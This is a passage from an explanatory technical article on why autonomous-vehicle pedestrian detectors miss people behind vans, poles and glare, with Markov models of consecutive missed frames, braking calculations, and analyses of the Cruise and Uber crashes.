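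A parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides their knees as well, and the comparison does not hold constant the total share of the body that is hidden, so the result does not mean that the ankle itself is so important. The figure for the head probably understates the effect of an object covering it, because the labels also count a point as hidden when the person's own body hides it. Someone walking away in full view is therefore labelled as having hidden eyes and a hidden nose, and the detectors found people seen from behind more reliably than others. Gilroy and colleagues also found that detection declined as occlusion increased, whether or not the head was visible, so a detector can still miss a person whose head is visible.

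A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is also harder to detect because people crossing the road usually appear side-on. The detectors in the European test missed side-on pedestrians 3.0 points more often than those facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than those facing away.

When the detector finds a half-hidden person, the planner could slow down as a precaution, provided the software can detect that the person is half hidden. Onyenweaku and colleagues propose a simple test that compares two estimates of distance. The first comes from the height of the detector's bounding box, since people look smaller when they are further away, and the second is the smallest distance that a separate network estimates anywhere inside the box. The two roughly agree for a fully visible person, but for someone behind a van the second is often the distance to the van. For an occluded pedestrian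 in one image, the first estimate was 20.8 metres and the second was 13.6. Multiplying the smallest distance by the box's height in pixels gives a score that is low when something nearer covers the person. Given one heavily occluded and one fully visible pedestrian from KITTI, the score identifies the occluded one about 91% of the time. But the test needs a box, so it can't be used for the 27% of largely occluded pedestrians that the detector misses.

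### What the camera can see past a parked van

The positions of the car, the van and the pedestrian determine how much of the pedestrian the camera sees. A straight line runs along the traffic-facing side of the van and extends forwards along the road. The camera is c metres to the traffic side of this line and D metres before the van's far corner. The last line of sight that clears the van touches that corner, having moved c metres towards the kerb over those D metres. By similar triangles, it moves another c·b/D metres towards the kerb over the next b metres. A pedestrian b metres beyond the corner therefore comes into view once some part of them is within c·b/D metres of the extended line.

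With c = 2, b = 0.5 and D = 20, this is 2 × 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.05 metres, or 5 centimetres. The camera can see only 5 centimetres behind the van's edge line, so the pedestrian has to be almost level with the side of the van before any part of them is visible. The table shows how far behind the line the camera can see from other distances, with c still at 2 metres:

| Camera to van's far corner | Pedestrian 0.5 m beyond it | 2 m beyond | 5 m beyond |
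|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.5 cm | 10 cm | 25 cm |
| 20 m | 5 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| 10 m | 10 cm | 40 cm | 100 cm |
| 5 m | 20 cm | 80 cm | 200 cm |

Suppose the pedestrian in the example is standing still, half a metre beyond the van, and is 40 centimetres wide, with 25 centimetres behind the line and 15 in front. From 40 metres away, the camera sees 17.5 centimetres of the pedestrian, or 44%. From 20 metres it sees 50%, and from 10 metres 63%. The drive from 40 to 10 metres takes 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h, or about 22 frames, and the pedestrian remains roughly half hidden throughout. Most of the remaining width comes into view only in the last few metres.

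If the pedestrian walks out instead, the partly hidden phase is short. At 1.4 metres a second, 40 centimetres of body clears the line of sight in about 0.3 seconds, or three frames. If the car is 1.8 metres wide with the camera in the middle, its near side is 1.1 metres from the van's edge line. If the car is 20 metres away when the pedestrian first becomes visible, the pedestrian reaches its path about 0.8 seconds later, and the car travels 11 metres in that time. Crashes like the one in Santa Monica, where a Waymo robotaxi struck a student, also raise the question of how much of such a short time the software can safely lose. The NTSB is investigating that crash.

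Driving a metre further from the van helps mainly because the pedestrian needs another 0.7 seconds to walk the extra metre. At 20 metres, it widens the view behind the van only from 5 to 7.5 centimetres.

Lower obstacles hide people from the feet up. If the bonnet of a parked car is one metre high, a camera behind the windscreen of an approaching car sees almost nothing below that height behind it. An adult 1.75 metres tall would be visible only from about the hips up, and miss rates in the European test were highest when the legs were hidden. Only the top 10 centimetres of a child 1.1 metres tall would be visible.

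### Behind a pole

A pole is narrower than a person, but it can hide one completely if it is much closer to the camera. A pole 15 centimetres thick and 5 metres from the camera hides a strip 1.2 metres wide at a distance of 40 metres (0.15 × 40 ÷ 5 = 1.2). That is twice the width of a cyclist seen from the front, who is about 60 centimetres wide.

A cyclist who moves across the camera's view soon leaves this strip, but one whose bearing (direction from the camera) hardly changes can stay in it much longer. Suppose a car waits at the end of a side street while a cyclist approaches along the main road at 18 km/h, on a path that will pass 3 metres in front of the camera. A signpost of the same thickness stands 5 metres along the main road and 35 centimetres further forward than the camera. The post completely hides the cyclist from 49 to 39 metres away. This lasts two seconds, or about 20 frames,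 during which the bearing changes by less than one degree. The post hides at least part of the cyclist from 60 to 32 metres away, for more than five seconds.

If the car rolls forward 30 centimetres, the hidden strip shifts by more than two metres at the cyclist's distance, and the cyclist comes into view.

For a moving car, an obstruction on the car itself is a greater risk than one on the street. If a car and a cyclist are on course to collide at constant speeds, their distances to the collision point shrink in proportion, so the cyclist stays at the same bearing from the car. A patch of dirt on the windscreen in front of the camera also stays at the same bearing, so it can hide the cyclist the whole way. A street pole rarely does this, because its bearing changes as the car approaches.

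### Glare and occlusion together

When a car drives towards a low sun, glare may wash out the visible half of a pedestrian who is partly hidden by a parked van. The van hides the half nearer the kerb, so the visible half is nearer the road and, if the sun is straight ahead, nearer the sun in the image. At 40 metres, the van's edge appears only 3 degrees to the side of the car's direction of travel. At 10 metres it is 11 degrees away, where the glare is usually weaker. Occlusion and glare are therefore both worst while the car is still far enough away to brake gently.

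The visible part of the pedestrian also covers very few pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which is plausible for a car camera, it is about 4 pixels wide and 43 high at 40 metres. A narrow streak of lens flare could cover most of it, but would leave more than half of an unobstructed pedestrian in view.

Separate tests of glare and occlusion can fail to reveal missed detections that occur only when the two combine. Suppose, with invented scores, that a detector gives a pedestrian 0.85 when fully visible in good light, 0.6 when fully visible in glare, 0.6 when half hidden in good light, and 0.35 when half hidden in glare. With a threshold of 0.5, neither test would record a missed detection, but the detector would miss the half-hidden pedestrian in glare.

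None of the benchmarks described so far measures the combined effect of glare and occlusion. The glare images that Gray and colleagues collected in Florida test the detection of traffic signs, and the test set of Gilroy and colleagues varies only the occlusion. Street images such as KITTI's contain both bad light and occlusion, but Gilroy and colleagues point out that one can't tell whether a pedestrian in them was missed because of occlusion, distance or lighting. A proper experiment would show the same pedestrian with and without the van, and with and without the sun. A simulator could do this, since Onyenweaku and colleagues have already rendered 573 simulated street scenes with and without the objects that hid people, to measure exactly how much of each person was visible. Adding a low sun would give all four cases, though the value of the results would depend on how realistic the simulated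 glare was.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road while one of its cameras was showing her legs. The crash happened at night, so sun glare was not a factor, and the car had lidar as well as cameras. The engineering firm Exponent gives the most detailed account, in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, cautions that the published version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

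The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking. Until then, the Cruise software had detected and tracked her correctly. She was thrown onto the Nissan's bonnet and roof, and within a second the software began to lose track of her. She landed face down in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The software last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. After that, it detected only that something occupied the space ahead, and it began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before the impact. The Cruise car hit her at 30 km/h.

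Just before the impact, almost all of her body was hidden from the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on, and they detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side collision it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't treat the position as valid. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove off again and dragged her for about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h.

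The left side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because its wheel sensors detected one wheel turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres, according to Koopman (2024) in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

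The software was mistaken about the pedestrian's position. To correct this, it would have had to infer from her two visible legs that the rest of her was under the car. A better label for the legs might not have helped. Exponent found that losing the label "pedestrian" did not contribute to the car's behaviour after the impact, because the collision software treats every object that isn't a vehicle as if it could be a person.

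Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent wrote in its summary that the car may not have been able to avoid her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, cites a later page of the same report to argue that braking when she entered the lane would have prevented contact. She was then 6.6 metres ahead. At the car's speed, stopping under hard braking (8 m/s²) takes about 4.2 metres, which leaves less than 0.3 seconds for the software to react and the brakes to engage. That might just have been enough if the software had still been tracking her.

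The Cruise car had a better opportunity to avoid the pedestrian earlier, when the Nissan hit her. It was then more than 20 metres from where it would later hit her, and at 28 km/h it could have stopped in half that distance. Exponent may have assumed a later reaction, but its conclusion is hard to follow from the published figures. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide or that she might end up in the Cruise car's lane.

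In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to the US regulator NHTSA, the company acknowledged that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests the simpler precaution of keeping a driverless car still after it hits a pedestrian until a person at the remote operations centre confirms that it is safe to move. This would have worked even though the software had the pedestrian's position wrong.

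## Missed detections that last over many frames

If the detector misses the pedestrian beside the van in one frame, it receives another image a tenth of a second later. Random sensor noise will have changed by then, but the sun and the van will be in almost the same place, so if glare or the van caused the miss, the detector may well miss the pedestrian again. A miss run is an unbroken series of frames in which the detector misses the same object.

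### The argument that missed frames cancel out

A reassuring argument about missed frames goes like this:

1. The camera delivers many images a second.
2. Each image is a fresh chance to detect the pedestrian.
3. Many misses in a row are therefore extremely unlikely.
4. The tracker bridges the few short gaps that remain, so the car still brakes in time.

Camera images arrive quickly and trackers bridge short gaps, but the idea that each frame gives the detector a fresh chance rests on the doubtful assumption that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. If misses were independent in this way, a detector that misses 20% of frames would miss two given frames in a row 4% of the time, three in a row 0.8% of the time, and nine in a row about once in two million tries.

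With glare and occlusion, successive frames are far from independent, because the detector receives nearly the same image each time unless the car turns or goes over a bump. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the van's far corner and the pedestrian stands half a metre beyond that corner. By the next frame, the car is 1.4 metres closer. The van's edge has moved by about 0.1 degrees in the camera's view, the pedestrian's image has grown by less than 4%, and the visible share of the pedestrian has risen by about 0.2 percentage points. The sun has moved 0.0004 degrees across the sky.

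A trained detector is a fixed calculation, so the same image always produces the same boxes, and very similar images usually produce similar scores. Scores vary a little from frame to frame because of photon noise, vibration and the way edges fall on the pixel grid. If the pedestrian's score is close to the confidence threshold, this variation makes the detection flicker on and off, and treating each frame as a fresh chance to detect the pedestrian is roughly right. But if glare has lowered the score to 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the variation is too small to raise the score above the threshold, and the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame until the light or the geometry changes.

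Salay and colleagues make a similar distinction for errors in measuring an oncoming car's position. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but they expect errors caused by the way the car's surface reflects to recur in every frame, because the surface stays the same. Missed detections caused by a low sun or a parked van are more like the reflection errors, since they also tend to recur across frames.

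Miss rates usually come from separate images, so they don't show whether a detector's misses are brief or last over many frames. The detector YOLOv8x, for instance, missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians on the KITTI benchmark. That could mean it would miss each of these pedestrians in about a quarter of the frames, at random, or that it would never find about a quarter of them and always find the rest. Only the second possibility would leave a car driving towards somebody its software never detects.

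### How often long miss runs start

In a hypothetical example, a camera takes ten frames a second, the detector misses an object in 20% of them, and a run of misses becomes a problem when it reaches nine frames, or 0.9 seconds.

If the frames are independent, a run of nine or more misses starts whenever nine misses follow a detection. The chance of a detection is 0.8 and the chance of nine misses is 0.2⁹, so the chance that such a run starts at any given frame is

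0.8 × 0.2⁹ ≈ 0.00000041

That is one start in 2.44 million frames. At ten frames a second, it takes about 244,000 seconds, or 68 hours.

A two-state Markov model drops the assumption that frames are independent. In each frame, the pedestrian is either "detected" or "missed", and the chance of each state depends on the state in the previous frame. The model needs only two probabilities, the chance of a miss after a detection and the chance of a miss after another miss. If the average run of misses lasts five frames, then after each missed frame the run has a 1/5 chance of ending and a 4/5 chance of continuing.

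The other number is the chance, a, that a miss follows a detection. It has to keep the overall miss rate at 20%. Over a long period, as many runs start as end, so

0.8 × a = 0.2 × 0.2, which gives a = 0.05

A run of nine or more misses now needs a detected frame (0.8), a switch to a miss (0.05) and eight further misses (0.8⁸, or about 0.168):

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.0067

A long run of misses starts once in 149 frames, or about once every 15 seconds. Such runs are roughly 16,000 times as frequent as they would be if misses were independent, although the detector misses the same share of frames in both cases.

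The average run doesn't have to be as long as five frames for this to happen. The table keeps the miss rate at 20% and changes only the average length of a run:

| Average miss run | Miss runs per minute | A run of 9 or more frames starts once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 frames (independent) | 96 | 68 hours |
| 2 frames | 60 | 4.3 minutes |
| 3 frames | 40 | 38 seconds |
| 5 frames | 24 | 15 seconds |
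| 10 frames | 12 | 12 seconds |

Most of the reassurance has already gone when the average run is two frames long.

These times count only driving with a pedestrian in view. In a single three-second encounter, or 30 frames, the chance of at least nine misses in a row is about 1 in 110,000 if misses are independent from frame to frame. It is about 1 in 6 in the Markov model where runs of misses average five frames.

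The two models also predict very different benefits from lowering the miss rate. With independent frames, halving it to 10% would increase the 68 hours to three and a half years. In the Markov model, the same change would only increase the 15 seconds to 30, if the average run stays at five frames.

A faster camera helps even less. At 30 frames a second, a gap of 0.9 seconds requires 27 misses in a row, which would happen about once in ten billion years if misses were independent from frame to frame. But if the average run of misses still lasts half a second because the sun and the van haven't changed, such a gap occurs once every 15 seconds under the Markov model, as before.

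Even the Markov model may be too optimistic, because it gives every run of misses the same chance of ending at each frame, however long the run has lasted. But the signpost in the previous section hides the cyclist completely for about 20 frames, so the chance of a detection is zero during that time. The chance is similarly low for a pedestrian in front of a saturated patch of sky until the car turns or the patch moves.

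### What the tracker can bridge

Trackers usually have one rule for starting a track, one for keeping it through a gap in detections, and one for ending it. The details differ between systems, and manufacturers rarely publish them.

The tracker treats a new detection as a tentative track and confirms it only after several consistent detections, for instance three in a row. This stops the car from braking for a litter bin that the detector mistakes for a pedestrian in a single frame. At ten frames a second, waiting for the second and third detections delays confirmation by 0.2 seconds.

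Once a track is confirmed, the tracker can keep it alive while the detector misses the object. This is coasting. The tracker predicts the object's position from its last known position and speed:

predicted position = last position + speed × time since the last detection

The prediction stays right for a pedestrian who stands still, but goes wrong when someone changes what they are doing. If the pedestrian by the van starts to walk at 1.4 metres a second just as a run of nine misses begins, they will have moved about 1.3 metres by the end of the run. That is far enough to put them in front of the car, while the coasted track is still beside the van.

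The tracker deletes a track after a set number of misses. Otherwise, the car would keep braking for people who had left and for false detections that had passed the confirmation rule. With a limit of nine frames, a false track lasts up to 0.9 seconds after its last detection, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 12 metres. With a limit of 30 frames, it would last up to three seconds. Longer coasting therefore bridges longer runs of misses but causes more unnecessary braking.

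Coasting cannot help with a pedestrian the detector has not yet detected, because there is no track to continue. In the Markov model above, one pedestrian in five comes into view during a miss run. The detector then misses them for another five frames on average, so the third detection arrives in the eighth frame at the earliest. That is roughly 0.8 seconds after the pedestrian came into view, about as long as the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van needed to reach the car's path. A monitor that looks for flickering detections would not react during the miss run either, because the pedestrian has not been detected at all.

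Deleting a track also erases its history, which the tracker needs to estimate speed. Suppose each detection locates a pedestrian with a typical error of 20 centimetres. The difference between two positions then has a typical error of 28 centimetres. If the two detections are 0.1 seconds apart, the speed estimate is off by 2.8 metres a second, which is twice walking pace and too large an error to distinguish standing from crossing. With detections one second apart, the error falls to 0.28 metres a second. So after the detector finds a lost pedestrian again, the software may need much of a second to estimate where they are going.

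### Fourteen missed frames in front of a stopped car

In one example, Salay and colleagues calculate how many missed detections make a crash possible. A car is driving at 40 km/h towards a stopped car, in clear summer weather in a small city. The moving car's detector uses lidar instead of a camera and processes ten frames a second. The car normally brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stops 4 metres from the other car.

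The tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections. Until then, the automated car keeps braking because the coasted track still shows the obstacle. Once the track is gone, the planner no longer has an obstacle to brake for, and in the worst case the automated car accelerates at 3.02 m/s². Salay and colleagues find from physics and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car and lasts 0.48 seconds, which rounds up to five frames at ten frames a second. The shortest dangerous run of missed detections is therefore 14 frames, with nine to lose the track and five more without braking.

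At 19.65 metres, the gentle braking has slowed the car from 11.1 to about 7.9 metres a second. During the 0.48-second interruption, the car speeds up to 9.4 metres a second and travels 4.2 metres, which leaves 15.5 metres. With the hardest braking in the example, 2.86 m/s², the car needs 15.4 metres to stop from that speed, so it can't stop in time if the interruption lasts much longer.

The number 14 is specific to this example. Braking at 2.86 m/s² is weak, so a car with ordinary brakes on a dry road could tolerate a longer gap before the required deceleration exceeded what its brakes can deliver. However, the count assumes that the car brakes again as soon as the detector finds the obstacle. If the tracker needs three detections to confirm a new track, the detector may already have found the stopped car in two of the five frames without braking, so 12 misses would be enough.

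Salay and colleagues go on to estimate how often 14 misses occur. They tested the detector on images with a car ahead. It missed that car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary images and in 4.5% of 67 images of crowded scenes. To allow for chance in the samples, they raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. The approach to the stopped car lasts at most 55 frames. If p is the miss rate and the frames are independent, the chance of at least 14 misses is

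Σ (55 choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 14 to 55

This gives about 1 in 87,000 approaches for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each type of scene is gives about 1 in 10,000 overall. Most of that comes from the crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because the allowance for chance is large with only 67 images.

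The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it treats any 14 misses during the approach as a crash, even if they are scattered. According to the paper, two separate groups of nine misses would be harmless because the tracker would compensate.

But the formula expresses the reassuring argument mathematically, so it also assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. According to the paper, this assumption is appropriate for typical cars but fails for unusual ones, since a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. As an illustration, if the miss rate is still 6.7% but runs of misses last five frames on average, 14 or more consecutive misses occur in about 3% of approaches. That is nearly 3,000 times the estimate for ordinary scenes, and it doesn't count scattered misses.

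### Long and short gaps in simulated driving

In a simulator, researchers can vary how long gaps in detection last separately from the share of frames in which the software detects an object. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) did this in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, using Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They gave Apollo the true positions of the objects around the car instead of simulated camera images, and used a two-state Markov model to remove some of the objects temporarily.

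In one scenario, the simulated car caught up with another vehicle and followed it to a red light. The vehicle ahead drove at an average of 7, 10 or 15 metres a second. Across the tests, Apollo received that vehicle's position between 0% and 100% of the time, and the average time before detection switched on or off was up to 10 seconds. Each combination of settings ran at least 30 times.

The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency until that frequency reached about 75%, then stopped improving. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection frequency, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

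For example, a system that misses the vehicle ahead in every other frame detects it only 50% of the time, but each gap lasts a tenth of a second, so the car hardly moves closer before the next detection. Another system detects the vehicle 90% of the time but loses it for two seconds once every 20 seconds. If the vehicle brakes during those two seconds, the car using this system may hit it, despite the higher detection rate.

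The 75% figure applies to this software and this scenario. The vehicle ahead was always in the car's path, so each new detection was enough for Apollo to determine that it had to slow down. The software also had weaknesses unrelated to detection. In another test, it failed to deal safely with a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road, even when it received the pedestrian's exact position.

The length of the gap also matters in a more recent simulation. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car with lidar following another vehicle on a motorway. Simple fixed rules controlled its following distance and emergency braking. With normal perception, there were no collisions. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of the runs ended in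 a collision, and the car began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in that time.

These collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared. The braking software treated it as newly detected and restarted its assessment of the danger. The shortest time to collision, the time left until impact if neither vehicle changes speed, fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds.

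At ten frames a second, 0.4 seconds is only four frames, which the tracker in the stopped-car example would have bridged easily. The tolerable gap depends on the speeds, the distance and how the software handles an object that disappears and returns, so neither four frames nor 14 is a general limit.

All of these gaps were artificial. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, came closer to realistic gaps by fitting their models to recordings of real traffic in Boston and Singapore. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, and compared its output with the hand-labelled positions of the objects. They then fitted a separate two-state model for each zone around the car at each of four levels of visibility, so the chance of detecting an object depends on where it is, how much of it is hidden, and whether the software detected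 it at the previous step.

The labels in nuScenes are half a second apart, so a model fitted to them can't represent gaps of one or two camera frames. Piazzoni and colleagues include occlusion in their models but leave weather and light for future work, so the models don't represent the effect of a low sun separately.

The team built one version for the front camera alone, one for lidar alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together, and ran each 500 times in three simulated scenarios. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of the runs with the camera version and in none of the runs with the other two. When the car followed a slower vehicle, it came within 1 metre of that vehicle in 61.6% of the runs with the camera version.

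Position errors, rather than missed detections, explain the result with the pedestrian. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the other versions did, but its position estimates were so inaccurate that the planner did not predict the collision. The fitting procedure counted a detection as correct if it was within 10 metres of the real object, so a good detection rate could coincide with large position errors. A short run of missed detections therefore does not guarantee safety, because the detections before and after it must also be accurate.

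### The Tempe crash

An Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The crash differs from cases of glare and occlusion because the software had detected her well in advance. It happened at night, under street lighting, and the car had lidar and radar as well as cameras. According to the NTSB, the car's driving software reported no sensor failures during the trip.

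Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. From then on, the software tracked her continuously but kept changing its mind about what she was. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her previous positions to predict her path. The NTSB's timeline shows the consequences:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
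|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
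| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

A tracker that loses an object and finds it again has the same problem. It has the object's current position but no record of how the object has been moving. The woman's successive positions would have shown her moving sideways, but the software restarted tracking without them each time it changed her label.

Besides losing the history, the software was at fault in assuming that a bicycle in a traffic lane was going the same way as the traffic. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, the label remained "bicycle", so the software had up to a second of history to work with, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It had no such assumption for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict their path from their movement, but only if it classified them as pedestrians in consecutive frames, and it never classified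 her as a pedestrian.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but then delayed braking for one second, a precaution Uber had added because of false alarms. By then it could no longer avoid the collision, and its design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so the car only began to slow gradually. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

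A test in the 2020 Apollo simulation imitates the tracking fault. The software detected a crossing pedestrian in every frame, but with a certain probability it lost the track and treated the pedestrian as a new obstacle. The car became less safe as this probability rose. Near 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict the path, and it didn't brake. When Apollo was following another vehicle, frequent short losses had been easier to handle than rare long ones. With a pedestrian crossing from the side, losing the track was dangerous even when no detections were missed, because the car has to predict the pedestrian's movement before the pedestrian is in front of it.

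After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's previous positions when the classification changes. Uber then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, which classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact, preventing the collision. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the previous positions.

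## How many missed frames a braking decision can absorb

At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres during each frame in which the detector misses the pedestrian. The more frames it misses, the harder the car has to brake to stop in the distance left once the pedestrian is detected. The car can still stop in time only if its brakes and tyres can deliver that braking.

### Required deceleration

Suppose an obstacle stands still at distance R, and the car approaches at speed v. The brakes start to work after the system's reaction time t, during which the car travels v × t. This leaves a distance of R − v × t. A car that slows at a constant rate a needs v ÷ a seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is v ÷ 2, so it travels v² ÷ 2a. Setting this equal to the distance left gives

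a = v² ÷ (2 × (R − v × t))

This is the required deceleration, the constant braking that would just avoid a collision.

In the scene with the van, v is 13.9 metres a second and R is 40 metres. The pedestrian is just outside the car's path, but a step or two would put them in it, so the calculation treats them as an obstacle. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4.2 metres before the brakes work and has 35.8 metres left. The required deceleration is 2.7 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. It rises if the detector misses the pedestrian at first:

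| Time missed | Frames missed | Distance when detected | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 40.0 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 5 | 33.1 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 10 | 26.1 m | 4.4 m/s² |
| 1.4 s | 14 | 20.6 m | 5.9 m/s² |
| 1.7 s | 17 | 16.4 m | 7.9 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 20 | 12.2 m | 12.0 m/s² |

The first second of missed detections raises the required deceleration by 1.7 m/s², and the next second raises it by another 7.6 m/s². The increase is larger because the 13.9 metres the car travels each second is a much larger share of the distance that remains. If the misses last longer than about 2.6 seconds, the car reaches the pedestrian before the brakes take effect.

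Tyre grip limits braking on a level road to at most the friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s², or roughly 8 to 10 m/s² for good tyres on dry asphalt. A car that needs 12 m/s² to stop in time therefore cannot do so. If it braked at 8 m/s² after two seconds of missed detections, it would still hit the pedestrian at 29 km/h.

Solving the formula for time gives the longest miss that the car can absorb:

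longest miss = R ÷ v − t − v ÷ (2 × hardest possible braking)

With braking of 8 m/s², the longest miss that still lets the car stop in time is 2.88 − 0.30 − 0.87 = 1.71 seconds, or 17 frames. Assuming 5 m/s² for a wet road, though the real value varies a lot with the tyres, the surface and the depth of the water, the longest miss is 1.19 seconds, or 11 frames. After a miss of 1.4 seconds, the car could still stop in time on the dry road, but on the wet one it would collide at 19 km/h. Low sun and wet asphalt occur together fairly often, for instance after a shower, and the road then reflects some of the sunlight towards the camera.

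Speed matters even more than grip. These are the frames that the car can miss from 40 metres away and still stop:

| Speed | Dry road (8 m/s²) | Wet road (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 39 | 36 |
| 40 km/h | 26 | 21 |
| 50 km/h | 17 | 11 |
| 60 km/h | 10 | 4 |
| 70 km/h | 5 | Cannot stop in time |

A faster car reaches the pedestrian sooner and needs more time to brake. With the same detector, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h in glare lets the braking decision absorb nine more missed frames on the dry road and ten more on the wet one.

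All of these counts are somewhat too high, because they assume that the brakes reach full strength instantly. If the 40 metres are measured from the camera rather than the front bumper, which may be two metres further forward, the car can miss one or two fewer frames. A tracker that needs three detections to confirm a pedestrian lowers the count by two more. If the software brakes no harder than 3 m/s² to keep passengers comfortable, the car can miss only two frames at 50 km/h. The 14 frames in the earlier stopped-car example aren't comparable with these counts, because that example used different speeds and much weaker brakes.

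### Why average scores hide the dangerous misses

Developers usually compare detectors by average scores such as mean average precision. In these scores, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane counts as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues use this example in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) to argue for scoring errors by the braking they require.

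The scene with the van also shows that the effect of missed frames depends on how they are grouped. Suppose a test set has 10,000 labelled views of pedestrians, and the detector misses 20 more than before. The share it finds falls by 0.2 percentage points however those misses are distributed, and few developers would worry about a drop that small. If the misses are the first frames of 20 separate approaches, the required deceleration in each rises from 2.7 to 2.8 m/s². If they are the first 20 frames of a single approach, it rises to 12 m/s² and the car hits the pedestrian.

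Time to collision, a common measure of urgency, is better but still incomplete, because the required deceleration also depends on speed. For a stationary obstacle, it is v ÷ (2 × (time to collision − t)). Two seconds from impact, a car at 30 km/h must brake at 2.5 m/s² and a car at 100 km/h must brake at 8.2 m/s².

Kaul and colleagues at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the University of Freiburg therefore calculate the required deceleration for every frame in which a detector misses an object. They use the same reaction time of 0.3 seconds and account for the object's own speed and acceleration. They call the highest value during the miss its Maximum Deceleration Rate and cap it at 10 m/s². For a stationary pedestrian, the calculation reduces to the formula above.

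They applied it to three detectors on recorded drives from two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In one Argoverse 2 recording, the BEVFusion detector missed a vehicle almost straight ahead for about 16 seconds, or some 160 frames. Yet the required deceleration peaked at only 2.4 m/s² in the first five seconds, while the car was closing in, and then fell to zero as both vehicles slowed to a stop.

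So a very long miss can require little braking, while a miss of 20 frames at the wrong moment can require more than the tyres can deliver. But the 16-second miss was harmless partly because BEVFusion wasn't driving. The researchers ran it on a recording, so its detections had no effect on the car, which slowed down anyway. A car that relied on BEVFusion might not have slowed down, and the required deceleration would then have kept rising.

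Kaul and colleagues report that 65% to 93% of the missed and false detections in their study fell below the criticality thresholds they had chosen. A miss counts as critical if it requires braking at 4 m/s² or more. With one of the lidar detectors, for example, 696 of 3,252 missed cars on nuScenes (21%) were critical.

Even that share is probably far too high, because the first step of the method selects any object that could conceivably collide with the car and ignores lanes and road edges. Roughly 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Without them, about one missed car in fifty would count as critical. A stricter selection, which follows one predicted path for each vehicle, cut the critical misses from 2,946 to 47, though it can overlook a collision caused by somebody changing course.

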